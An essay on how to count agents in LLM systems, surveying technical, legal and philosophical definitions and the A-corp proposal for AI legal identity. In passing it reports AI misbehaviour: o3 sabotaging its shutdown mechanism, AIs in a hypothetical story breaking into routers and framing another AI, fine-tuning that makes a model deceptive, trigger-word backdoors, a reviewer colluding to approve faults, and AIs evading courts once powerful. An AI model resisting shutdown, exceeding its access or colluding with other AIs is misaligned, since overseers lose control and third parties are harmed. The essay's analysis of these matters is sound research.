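# One agent or several: counting agents when LLM contexts exchange information through code

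## The parts of an LLM system and the meanings of "agent"

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers build software that calls an LLM many times, often with different instructions, and uses ordinary code to pass text from one call to the next. These products write software, search the web and handle office procedures, and their makers usually call them "AI agents" or "multi-agent systems". Engineers, vendors and researchers disagree about how many agents such a system contains. When a script passes text between two prompts, some people count two agents, some count one, and some count the script as well. The count matters because a safety assessor reasons differently about a single decision-maker than about several that check each other.

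### How a loop of calls becomes an "agent"

Strictly speaking, a model is a trained LLM, which is one set of numerical weights. A company can serve the same weights to thousands of users at once. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, describes the model as having no memory between calls and no loop of its own, so it answers one prompt and stops.

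Everything specific to a task therefore has to be in the text of the call, which is called the context. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides the context into an instruction (the "system prompt", which sets the general behaviour), a description of the current state (such as the dialogue so far), and the task itself. Developers measure its length in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word.

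A model that only produces text cannot open a file or send an email, but it can request these actions through a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it in an agreed format. The software around the model holds the passwords and the function, so it runs the function and puts the result into the next context.

The software repeats this step in a loop. It sends a context to the model, the model returns a tool call, and the software carries out the call, appends the result and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit. A run is one context carried forward in this way from the start of a task to its end, and "an agent" in an incident report often means a run.

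A system with more than one context needs intermediary code, the ordinary software that carries, changes, selects or stores the information passed between contexts. Developers also call it glue code, a scaffold or a harness, and they use these words loosely. In its glossary, Hugging Face tries to separate the last two. The scaffold is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, rules for what stays in the context), while the harness is the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Hugging Face also notes that some products use "harness" for everything except the model.

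"Orchestrator" and "subagent" describe roles in a system. An orchestrator determines which context runs next and what that context receives. It can be fixed code or an LLM context. A subagent is a context that another context has started in order to do part of its task.

### A coder, a script and a reviewer

Suppose a user asks a programming product to fix a bug. The product works in a coder context, which has tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. By the time it has a fix, this context holds the request, the files, the test results and a few abandoned attempts, 40,000 tokens in all. A script then extracts the 2,000-token code change and places it in a second context, the reviewer, which has no tools and is instructed to look for faults. The reviewer returns a 200-token verdict, which the script adds to the coder's context. The coder revises the fix, and the exchange repeats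 until the reviewer approves or five rounds have passed. Both contexts use the same model, and the script carries both forward from round to round, so the task produces two runs.

The coder and the reviewer exchange very little. Over five rounds, the reviewer receives at most 10,000 tokens of code, much of it repeated from earlier versions, and the coder receives at most 1,000 tokens in return. The 40,000 tokens of history never reach the reviewer. They are private state, which is information that one context keeps between calls and the others cannot read. Yoav Goldberg has proposed a criterion for separate agents based on private state.

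The number of agents in this system depends on what is counted. The user deals with one product, which takes in a bug report and returns a fix, so one is a reasonable answer. Someone who counts models also gets one, since a single set of weights produces every word from both contexts. If the developer moves the reviewer to another company's model, however, there are two models but still one product. Someone who counts contexts gets two in either case. Someone else might also count the script, because it selects what the reviewer receives and ends the exchange after five rounds, and get three, though people dispute whether code of this kind can be an agent at all.

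A reader's comment under the Hugging Face glossary proposes separating an agent definition, the file that describes how an agent behaves, from an agent instance, a running process that a program creates from that file. If three users start the product at the same time, the system has one model, two definitions (coder and reviewer), and six instances. An unexplained number of "agents" in a product announcement or an incident report could be any of these three counts.

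### The definitions in use

The broadest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent, for them, is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides that follows the book, lists humans, robots, software robots and thermostats as examples, and writes the behaviour of an agent as a function:

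f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all sequences of percepts (everything the agent has received so far) and A is the set of actions. The formula fits an LLM context rather well, because the context is a written record of what has come in, and each call turns that record into the next output. (Most systems pick the output partly at random, so f strictly gives a probability for each action. Nothing about the count depends on this.)

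The coder, the reviewer and the product as a whole all fit the formula. So does the script, because it receives a code change and passes it on. An analyst can count three agents (the parts), one (the whole), or four, with three inside the fourth. Agents that contain other agents are normal in this tradition. Willison's *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*, a running collection of rival definitions, quotes another textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which lists humans, companies and countries as agents, though companies consist of humans.

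The formula also helps explain why somebody might count the model as the only agent. If the system prompt is the first percept, the coder and the reviewer are the same function f applied to different histories, but if it is part of the program, they are two functions. Russell and Norvig's definition fits both readings, so it doesn't determine how many agents there are.

Weber takes the second option. She surveyed 22 systems from research papers and vendor documents and needed a unit small enough to describe them all, so she calls any prompt-and-response component an AI agent, whether or not it has tools. In earlier work she called the same thing an "LLM component". In her account, an agent's prompt makes it the agent it is, and the model that processes the prompt is in principle interchangeable. On this definition the example has two agents, and it still has two if the developer changes the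 model behind one of them.

Weber's survey also leaves guardrail agents out of its description of the architecture and its count of agent calls per task. These agents check the inputs and outputs of other agents against safety rules and can block an action. Weber compares them to logging or access control in ordinary software. A reviewer that looks for bugs would be counted because it helps with the task. If the developer rewrote its prompt so that it only enforced a security policy, its calls would no longer be counted, although a safety assessor would probably care about it more than before. The exclusion is sensible for a survey of architectures, but anyone who takes a number of agent calls from such a survey should know about it.

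In *Context Engineering*, Vishnyakova (2026) instead defines an agent as the software construct around the model, made up of control logic, tools, memory, and policies on what it may do and when it must hand over to a human. The LLM is a component that this construct calls. By this definition, the coder, the script and the reviewer make one agent because together they have one piece of control logic and one owner. She defines agents this way for the sake of accountability. The company that owns the agent sets its permissions and is responsible for what it does, and swapping the model changes neither. She does allow for multi-agent systems, in which several specialised agents work together, but each would need to be a construct of this kind, so a second prompt alone would hardly be enough.

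Vishnyakova and Weber agree that an agent can survive a change of model, though they disagree about what survives. By contrast, the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which Hugging Face reports as common usage, implies, if read literally, that a new model in the old harness makes a new agent. If a company tested "the agent" in March and replaced the model in June, whether the test covers the agent now in use depends on which definition the company adopts.

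A fourth approach classifies components by who chooses the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" and contrasts them with a path that a developer has coded beforehand. Weber describes such a path, a workflow, as a sequence of steps, possibly with branches, that developers set in advance and no model composes during the run. On this approach, the coder is an agent because it selects its own tool calls. The reviewer, which reads a change and returns a verdict, is a workflow step that uses an LLM, so the system has one agent.

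The alternation between the two is harder to classify. Code makes the coder and reviewer take turns, which makes it a workflow. But the reviewer's verdict determines how many rounds the exchange takes, up to five, and Weber notes that some authors reserve the phrase "autonomous multi-agent system" for designs where an LLM determines the number of calls. The example meets that condition in part, because the reviewer can end the exchange early but can't extend it past the limit. Many real systems are probably just as hard to classify.

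In Anthropic's research product, by contrast, a lead agent decides how many subagents to start while the system is running. It studies the user's question, makes a plan and starts the subagents, each with its own context. In the lead agent's prompt, Anthropic recommends a single agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

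OpenAI describes an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", wording that Willison found in press material from October 2025 and considers much too vague. By this definition the agent is the product, so the count is again one, but for a different reason.

| Definition | What it treats as an agent | Agents in the example | A change that would alter the count |
|---|---|---|---|
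| Russell and Norvig | Anything that perceives and acts | Three parts, one whole, or all four | None needed; the analyst draws the boundary |
| Weber | A prompt-and-response component | Two | A third prompt, for instance one that writes tests, makes three |
| Vishnyakova | The software around the model | One | A reviewer with its own control logic, tools, memory and policies makes two |
| Anthropic | An LLM that uses tools in a loop and directs its own work | One, the coder | Tools for the reviewer, and freedom to choose among them, make two |
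| OpenAI, in Willison's collection | A system that works independently for a user | One, the product | A separate review product makes two |

### The demands of older multi-agent research

Computer scientists were building systems of several agents decades before LLMs, and they required more of an agent than any row of the table does. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) gave four properties of an agent under what they called a weak and fairly uncontroversial notion of the term. Autonomy means that the agent operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents through some kind of communication language. Reactivity means that it responds in good time to changes around it, and pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

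The coder fits this list reasonably well. It responds to test results and picks its own next action. But its autonomy is weaker than it looks, because its internal state is its context, which the surrounding software assembles. In Anthropic's research product, for instance, the software truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan to an outside memory.

*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) added a test for the system as a whole. It lists four characteristics of a multi-agent system: each agent has incomplete information or capabilities, there is no global control, data is decentralised, and computation is asynchronous, meaning that the agents work at the same time without waiting for each other in a fixed order. The example clearly has the first characteristic, since the reviewer never receives the coder's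 history. Its data is arguably decentralised, if we ignore that the script can read both contexts. It lacks the other two characteristics because the script controls the whole exchange and the coder does nothing until the verdict comes back.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) used these demands to make a general objection to how LLM developers describe their systems. Michael Wooldridge, who helped to write both of the older definitions, also co-wrote this paper. They accept that LLM agents are reactive and proactive, but find that they lack social behaviour, because developers train most models individually to answer users and then script the cooperation through prompts, workflows or an orchestrator. They argue that several so-called multi-agent systems amount to a majority vote among independent answers, a useful but old technique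 known as an ensemble.

They also searched the LLM literature from 2022 to 2025 for asynchrony and found 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed it, compared with a list of more than 1,400 articles on multi-agent LLM systems. The two numbers do not come from one controlled sample, so the ratio is rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that few works address asynchrony explicitly. Consistent with this, Weber later found in a survey that central control dominated in 2025, at least among published case studies from one popular framework.

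The part of the objection about asynchrony applies to the coder and the reviewer for now, but people could build these systems differently. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and that the subagents could not coordinate with each other. It expected asynchronous operation to be worth the added complexity.

The part about social ability is less secure because it depends on the standard applied. The 1995 notion requires only interaction through a communication language, and a code change followed by a written verdict might pass. La Malfa and colleagues want agents that can reason about each other's goals, negotiate, and enlist each other's help. The 1998 paper falls somewhere between the two. Its agents interact "when appropriate", which suggests that they have some say in the matter. The coder cannot choose to consult the reviewer early or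 skip the review, because the script controls when they interact.

Developers need a word for a component with its own prompt and job, and "agent" is the one that caught on. In *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2026), Cho, Han and colleagues at Samsung concede that many LLM systems lack the coordination and negotiation of true multi-agent systems. They then adopt what they call a practical view, in which an agent is an LLM, or a module built on one, in a loop of observation and action. Their own system runs an orchestrator, a tool-calling agent and a general chat agent on a single base model with different prompts, so they count three agents where a count of models would give one.

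La Malfa and colleagues fairly state the same reply as an opposing view, that simple orchestrators and workflows are enough to coordinate complex systems, and that the big frameworks treat agents as parts that an orchestrator manages. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. But when the company analyzed a separate browsing benchmark, it found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from being able to read and write more text, which does not require agents that are social in any interesting sense.

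Wooldridge and Jennings would have accepted part of this reply, since they wrote in 1995 that agreement on terminology hardly matters if people are building useful applications. But they also warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term, and for some listeners it seems to have become one. In May 2026, Boris Mann wrote that "'11 AI agents' is meaningless as a phrase" and compared it to having 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs open (quoted by Willison).

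The practical reply is good enough for naming parts, but it doesn't justify applying researchers' conclusions about autonomous, asynchronous agents to those parts. Someone who reads that a product contains "a coding agent and a review agent" may picture two colleagues and assume that the second can ask to see the first one's notes or raise an alarm without waiting for a turn. Calling the reviewer in the example an agent doesn't enable it to do either. It receives 2,000 tokens when the script delivers them and can respond with at most 200.

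## Choosing what the count is for

Suppose the coder's fix removes the bug but opens a security hole. The reviewer approves it in the second round, the user installs it, and someone later steals customer records through the hole. The customers' lawyer wants to know whom to sue. The product's designer wants to know why the reviewer approved the fix, and whether it was looking for faults at all. An engineer who plans to retrain the model on secure code needs to know which behaviours the training will change. A philosopher may ask whether the coder and the reviewer would be one mind or two, if there is any mind there.

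Each of them needs to count something different, which becomes clear if the developer changes one feature of the product at a time.

- The developer moves the reviewer to another company's model but still runs the whole product. The engineer now has two models to retrain instead of one, while the lawyer still starts with the same operator.
- A second firm takes over the reviewer and runs it as a service on the original model. The lawyer now has two firms to look at, and the engineer still has one model.
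- The developer rewrites the reviewer's prompt so that it tries to get fixes approved quickly. The designer can now explain both contexts by one goal, where before there were arguably two. Nothing changes for the lawyer or the engineer.
- The script stops opening a second context and adds the review instructions to the end of the coder's context. If a mind goes with a single conversation, two candidates have become one, although the firm and the model are the same as before.

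Any of the four counts can change while others stay where they were, so no single number will serve all four people.

### Tying an action to a person

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat the lawyer's question and the designer's question as two separate legal problems. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets a Claude app speed up a slow home network and Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some copies consult a network service that runs on GPT-7, cheap open-source Qwen agents examine the router and nearby access points, and the user's Alexa coordinates with the rest.

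Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been connecting through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. One or more of the AIs had found vulnerable routers and entered default passwords. The Qwen agents no longer exist. MeshBoost, a mapping service, claims that its AIs only relay data. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude authorised one of the connections, but nobody recognises that agent.

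The eighteen Claudes could be one agent, since they started as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. For some legal purposes the count doesn't matter, because a court could hold the right person responsible without deciding it. Thin identity, as the authors call it, ties each action of an AI to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether that person did something wrong. They compare it to the rules that make banks find out who is behind an account.

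Thin identity is still hard to achieve, partly because people have reasons to hide. In one version of the story, a single user tricks GPT-7 into building a network of hijacked machines, and its Qwen helpers lay a trap for an innocent Claude. Starting a new instance of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Even someone who has done nothing malicious may prefer untraceable AIs, in case one of them makes an expensive mistake.

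### Separating agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans liable for what AIs do will leave many harms undeterred. If a Walmart employee kills people, a legal system that could punish only Walmart would miss the person best able to prevent it. Similarly, developers and users cannot foresee or watch every decision an AI makes, and if they could, there would be little point in delegating to it. So Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalize the AI itself, for instance by taking assets it needs for its goals.

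This requires thick identity, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. A pair of twins, Anna and Betty, shows why. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand over her property before a court can seize it. The law then has to treat them as one and punish both.

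The twins have the same genes in both versions, and only their goals change. The same could be true of two copies of a model. If both want users to get help, it makes no difference to either which of them provides it, but if each wants to provide the help itself, they are rivals. Philosophers call this second kind of goal indexical, because it refers to whoever has it.

There is a little evidence about how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The result is weak evidence for any particular count, since the added words also make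 the shutdown sound much more serious.

Nobody can yet reliably sort AIs by their goals. Instances can start and end within seconds, models from different companies can work on one task, and an agent can receive new weights, a new prompt and a new history until nothing original is left. Observers also have to infer goals from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike for different reasons. In the running example, a reviewer may approve a faulty fix to please the coder or because it missed the fault.

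### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid this problem with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners must disclose their identities. One AI receives a secret digital key that gives it full control of the company. That AI can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. In the home-network story, one Claude might get a token to inspect settings but not change them, while another could get one to spend up to $100. A bank or seller checks the token against a public registry and doesn't need to know whether it is dealing with the same Claude as yesterday.

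For thin identity, each signed action can be traced to an A-corp and then to its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud, or where an owner ordered the wrongful act.

This works for signed actions. But in the story, the harmful act was entering a default password on someone else's router. No bank or seller was there to check a token, so there may be no signature to trace. The paper accepts that voluntary registration would not be enough, and the gaps it lists include AIs that lie about who they are and accidents that harm strangers. It proposes a legal duty to register AIs and check their credentials, with penalties for both sides. That would probably make unregistered agents rarer, but it wouldn't make a router keep a record. The scheme seems much better suited to payments and contracts than to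 the intrusion in the story.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge through incentives. Any AI with a goal needs resources, above all computing power, and the A-corp holds them. If the keyholder gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the resources on something else, and the keyholder has no legal remedy. The keyholder will therefore share broad powers only with AIs whose goals it trusts. Suppose one Claude controls the A-corp and has to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, and extend its powers as trust grows. Over time, the A-corp comes to pursue one coherent set of goals, and no outsider has to work out which AIs share them.

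Keyholders will make mistakes, because AIs may misjudge other AIs' goals or even their own. The argument then relies on selection. An A-corp whose managers work against each other wastes its assets, runs out of money and can no longer buy computing power. The A-corps that survive are those that happened to organise themselves well.

The incentive argument works only if the keyholder has lasting goals. If the coder only wants to close this bug tonight, it loses nothing it cares about when a court fines the A-corp next month. Many LLM contexts today are like this. The authors also note in a footnote that a human owner whose goals differ from the AI's can take the assets out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners might pay AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. Without something like that, an AI whose goals differ from the owner's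 has much less reason to protect the company's property.

Selection is also limited because it removes companies for losing money, which is only loosely related to whether their goals are coherent. Human companies can survive for decades with departments that undermine each other. And selection acts after the harm has happened.

The problem with the twins also arises with companies. Suppose copies of one model run two A-corps, and each copy is content if either company succeeds. Legally, there are two agents with one set of goals. The copies can put the risky work in a company with few assets and keep the money in the other, much as human owners do with subsidiaries. The A-corp proposal addresses the related worry that AIs will create a company for every instance, replying that registration and capital cost money and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. Those costs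 limit the number of companies but don't ensure that there is one company per set of goals. A fine would still deter the copies, though less strongly, because it would reduce the pair's total money. The proposal does give courts an entity they can fine, but whether that entity is also a unit of goals would have to be checked case by case.

The paper raises and answers several objections. One is that fines only work on beings with fears and desires. The paper replies that it uses such words only to describe behaviour, and that a system that changes course when costs change will also respond to legal costs. An accompanying online simulation lets readers watch LLMs react to different legal incentives. The demonstration is useful, but reacting to a described penalty is easier than protecting real assets for years.

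Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, and that A-corps would help it gain that power. The authors reply that A-corps lead AIs to gather resources where courts can see and seize them, that a profitable legal path makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to defend the legal order. This reply is plausible for an AI that expects to remain within reach of the courts, but it does little to address the objectors' main worry, an AI that expects to escape them. The authors concede that A-corps cannot solve alignment alone.

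They answer the objection that AIs would end up with much of the economy by arguing that the gains from automation may well go to a few AI companies otherwise, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would restrain them. But they grant that the bill deserves part of the criticism, because it makes an automated company pay for harm its agents cause without requiring a registry, keys or ownership disclosure that would help a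 victim identify the company.

### Several ways to be the same AI

The engineer's question is about weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which a small change to the weights affected a model's behavior broadly. In one, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave violent, deceptive and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, while versions fine-tuned on secure code did not. Later work traced this to "persona vectors", directions in the model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a trait such as malice across many topics. Training seems to shift a model along such a direction more easily than it teaches one narrow habit.

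If the engineer retrains the coder on careless examples, the reviewer may therefore get worse too, even though nobody trained it to review. Shared weights make this joint change likely but don't guarantee it. Researchers have trained models that turn malicious only when a trigger word appears in the context. Similarly, a developer could reward the coder for passing tests and the reviewer for critiques that people rate highly. Because the prompts specify the model's job, one set of weights could end up with two fairly separate groups of habits.

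The phrase "the same model" is imprecise. Two models can share an original training run but have different weights because of later fine-tuning. They may share knowledge, habits and flaws, so an engineer tracing the effects of a past training mistake might count them as one, but should count two when predicting the effect of the next update.

Contexts can also share a training signal. Suppose the developer rewards both the coder and the reviewer whenever the final fix passes a hidden set of tests. Both learn whatever raises that reward, including ways of working together, even if they run on different companies' models. If the reviewer's reward depends instead on the faults it finds, training optimizes the two for different goals.

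Sharing a context is different again, because later steps in a context can use the activations, or internal values, that the LLM computed for every earlier token. A reviewer whose instructions come at the end of the coder's context can use the activations from all 40,000 tokens of the coder's work. In the original design, the reviewer gets 2,000 tokens of code and has to compute its own activations. Contexts that can search the same store of notes fall in between, since they share text but not activations.

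People rarely have to separate these things in each other, because one human body normally comes with one memory, one upbringing and one set of aims. Plants are harder to count, and AI safety researchers have used an aspen called Pando to make this point. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from one root system. Someone felling trees should count trunks, since cutting one down leaves the others standing. A geneticist can count one organism. If a gardener plants a cutting a hundred miles away, the geneticist still counts one, but someone who studies how disease spreads through roots now counts two.

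The weights of a model are a little like Pando's genes, and a shared store of notes is a little like its roots. The comparison helps counter the assumption that there must be one natural unit to count, as there usually is with people. It's less helpful for predicting what an AI will do because, unlike Pando's trunks, contexts can receive different instructions, and a developer can change how they're connected in an afternoon.

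### Which processes would make up one mind

The philosopher's question is which processes in LLMs, and which of their outputs, belong to the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin call this the individuation problem. It doesn't assume that LLMs really have minds, because even someone who treats an LLM's "beliefs" as a useful fiction has to decide whose beliefs they are.

If the model is the mind, the coder and the reviewer share one mind with every other conversation running on the same weights. Few philosophers accept this, because a model behaves so differently from one context to the next that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Counting by hardware works no better, because companies may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve many unrelated users at once.

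Most of the literature has therefore moved to something like a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. The example has two of these. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a thread, an entity that follows the memory of the conversation even if the model changes. If the product moves the coder, but not the reviewer, to a stronger model in the third round, there are still two minds on the thread view. On the virtual instance view there are three in total, because the coder was one mind before the change and another after it.

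Beckmann and Butlin favor the virtual instance, because a new model cannot use the old one's activations and must reread the transcript to compute its own. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had an internal feature for "rabbit" active before it began the line. If another model took over halfway, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

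Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. He compares chatbot characters to Frodo Baggins in a passage that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes and disputes. Beckmann and Butlin answer that far more than the transcript connects the steps. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

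This corrects the picture of an LLM starting afresh with every word. But Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rereads the transcript and rebuilds nearly identical values. So the transcript and the weights, the two things Birch allowed, determine almost everything the links carry. Birch could accept the mechanism and still deny that it amounts to a lasting mind. More measurements of this kind are unlikely to settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what a lasting mind requires.

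Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas, stable characters with their own values and traits. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and found that a few directions explained most of the internal differences between the roles (four directions covered 70% in Google's Gemma 2). One direction runs from the usual helpful assistant to stranger characters, and long conversations can push a model along it until it claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation and edited the stored values from the model's own earlier turns. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with the edit and ten times without. It always called itself a "language model" with the edit and a "ghost in the machine" without it. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from a single model.

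On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts only as long as one conversation keeps the same persona. The example then contains two minds, or more if either context changes persona. On the model-persona view, every appearance of a persona in a given model is the same mind. The coder and the reviewer probably both act as the helpful assistant, so they would be one mind, and that same mind would also be serving every other customer. This view depends on personas having real boundaries, and the evidence for that is still partial.

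### Convention and prediction

With so many possible answers, the count may seem to be only a convention. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels for counting LLMs and, according to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, argues that different contexts call for different levels. This seems right about the choice of unit. A geneticist who counts one Pando does not disagree with a woodcutter who counts 47,000 trunks.

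But once someone has chosen a question, some answers work better than others. An engineer who treats the coder and the reviewer as separate models may retrain one and forget to test the other. A court that blames Anna for everything won't deter an indifferent Betty. Claims about goals can also fail. If the coder and the reviewer share the goal of getting the fix approved, we would expect the reviewer to let through faults it can recognise. A developer can test this by planting such faults. If the reviewer reports nearly all of them, two goals explain its behaviour better than one.

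Some philosophers make prediction the test for minds too. Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so they favour instances over models as the holders of these states. Beckmann and Butlin extend the argument to personas, because knowing which persona is active helps predict what the model will do next. That is a good reason to keep track of personas, but a weaker one for counting them as individuals. Someone who believes in one mind per conversation can use the same information and say the mind's personality has changed. People said the railway worker Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain, yet the standard view is that one person lived through the accident. Beckmann and Butlin call this way of treating personas coherent, though not compulsory. When two counts lead to the same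 predictions, choosing between them seems to be a matter of convention, or of what one values.

Legal counts are partly conventional in another way, because a legislature can decide who the defendant is. Its decision can still change how AIs behave. If the incentive argument for A-corps is even partly right, AIs would begin to organise themselves around the units the law invented, and those units would then help to predict what the AIs do.

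For the coder and the reviewer in their original form, with one operator and one model, the counts are as follows.

| Question | Suitable unit | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to answer for the stolen records? | The person or company behind the action (thin identity) | One, the operator; two if the user was also careless |
| Which AI-run company could a court fine? | A registered A-corp | None at present; one if the law required A-corps and the product ran under a single registration |
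| Whose goals explain the approval? | A set of contexts with one coherent set of goals (thick identity) | Two if the reviewer reports faults it recognises; one if it only wants the fix approved |
| Which behaviours are likely to change together after retraining? | A set of weights | One, unless training has separated the two roles |
| Which processes would belong to one mind, if any do? | Disputed; most often a single conversation | Two on the virtual instance and thread views; one on the model-persona view; no lasting mind for Birch |

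## Testing whether several contexts could be replaced by one

Contexts are easy to count because the software that makes the calls can log each one, but their number may only reflect how a developer organised the code. If one context could do the work of both the coder and the reviewer without changing how the product behaves, a safety assessor learns very little from counting them as two agents. The assessor can check this by examining the design for information that one context contains and the others cannot read, or by merging the contexts and comparing the results.

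### Private state that lasts between calls

In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, Goldberg (2024) argues that many systems called multi-agent are single agents with a modular design. He imagines a program that teaches a user about a topic. It calls a "retrieval agent" to fetch documents, a "relevance agent" to filter them and a "summarization agent" to write the summary. A developer could rename all three as tools, or fold the filter into the retrieval step. Either change would alter the number of agents but not what the program does, so the number depends on how the developer describes the program.

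Goldberg asked on social media what separates several agents from one complicated agent, and he rejects most of the answers because they also apply to a single agent. Modules are good engineering in any program, since they let two teams write the coding and search parts separately. Developers give each role its own prompt and tools largely because LLMs perform poorly with very long prompts and long lists of tools, but a single agent could load the right prompt for each step. It can also send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or start two searches at once. If three contexts each write a summary and a fourth merges them, Goldberg calls the result an ensemble, and he worries that people who call it "multi-agent" will overlook what statisticians already know about ensembles.

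None of these features is necessary either, in his view. Two agents can be exact copies, with the same model, prompt and tools. They count as two because of state that other agents cannot observe and that persists from one invocation to the next, affecting what the agent does.

The second requirement rules out many systems that look like teams. Suppose a coding agent needs documentation and asks a search agent to find it. The search agent takes several steps, returns the documents and stops. When the coding agent asks again, the search agent begins with an empty history. Goldberg compares this to a function call in ordinary software, where the program sets aside memory for the function, runs it and then clears the memory. If the search agent kept its history, it could handle a request such as "find more of the same", and Goldberg would count it as a separate agent.

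Another of Goldberg's examples is nearly identical to the case of the coder and the reviewer. He counts one agent using a stateless tool if the reviewer starts afresh each round and sees only the current code. He counts two agents if the reviewer remembers earlier rounds, so that it can check whether the coder fixed the fault it reported in round one, or notice that a later version has brought back an old fault.

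However, he requires that at least some of the agents hold lasting private state, and the coder holds 40,000 tokens of it even when the reviewer starts afresh. Read literally, that requirement could make the system multi-agent. His verdict on the fresh reviewer suggests a stricter rule, that a component without lasting private state is a tool of some component that has it. Under that rule, the number of agents is the number of components with lasting private state.

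The remembering reviewer is also less clear-cut than it looks. It has no tools, so its history consists of code that the coder wrote and verdicts that the coder received, and the coder already has nearly all of it. The reviewer's only private information is its instructions, which never change, and any reasoning that the software keeps between rounds but leaves out of the 200-token verdict. If the software discards that reasoning, almost none of what the reviewer remembers is private, and it is doubtful whether the reviewer and coder count as two agents under the criterion. The reviewer in Goldberg's version may also keep the results of a static analysis, an automatic check that examines code without running it. The coder never sees those results, so that reviewer more easily counts as a separate agent.

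Goldberg thinks a single agent would find it much harder to reproduce a system of asynchronous actors. In the actor model, a way of designing concurrent software, a component sends a message and continues without waiting for a reply. Messages can arrive while it is busy, and it can answer, ignore or reject them. Meanwhile, other actors may be changing the files it is working on. One loop can play each part in order when components take turns, but actors have no set order, and what one does can depend on which message arrived first. Goldberg wrote in 2024 that most LLM systems were not asynchronous in this way, and the coder and the reviewer aren't either.

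### Saving the state in code

There is an obvious objection to the criterion, which Goldberg raises himself in a footnote. Software can turn any agent with a memory into a function without one. Let x be the input, s the current state, y the output and s′ the new state. Then the agent is

(y, s′) = f(x, s)

The function f keeps no state between calls. Ordinary code saves s′ and passes it back in at the next call, so the reviewer with memory is a stateless function plus a store. Programmers often do this in systems that serve many users. Goldberg replies that any software can implement any other software, and asks readers to assume that this does not happen and to treat it as cheating if it does.

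This reply excludes too much, because every LLM agent depends on ordinary code to save its history and send it back with each call, as Waites points out in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (2026). If saving state in code counted as cheating, the remembering reviewer and the coder would both be ruled out, along with every other LLM agent.

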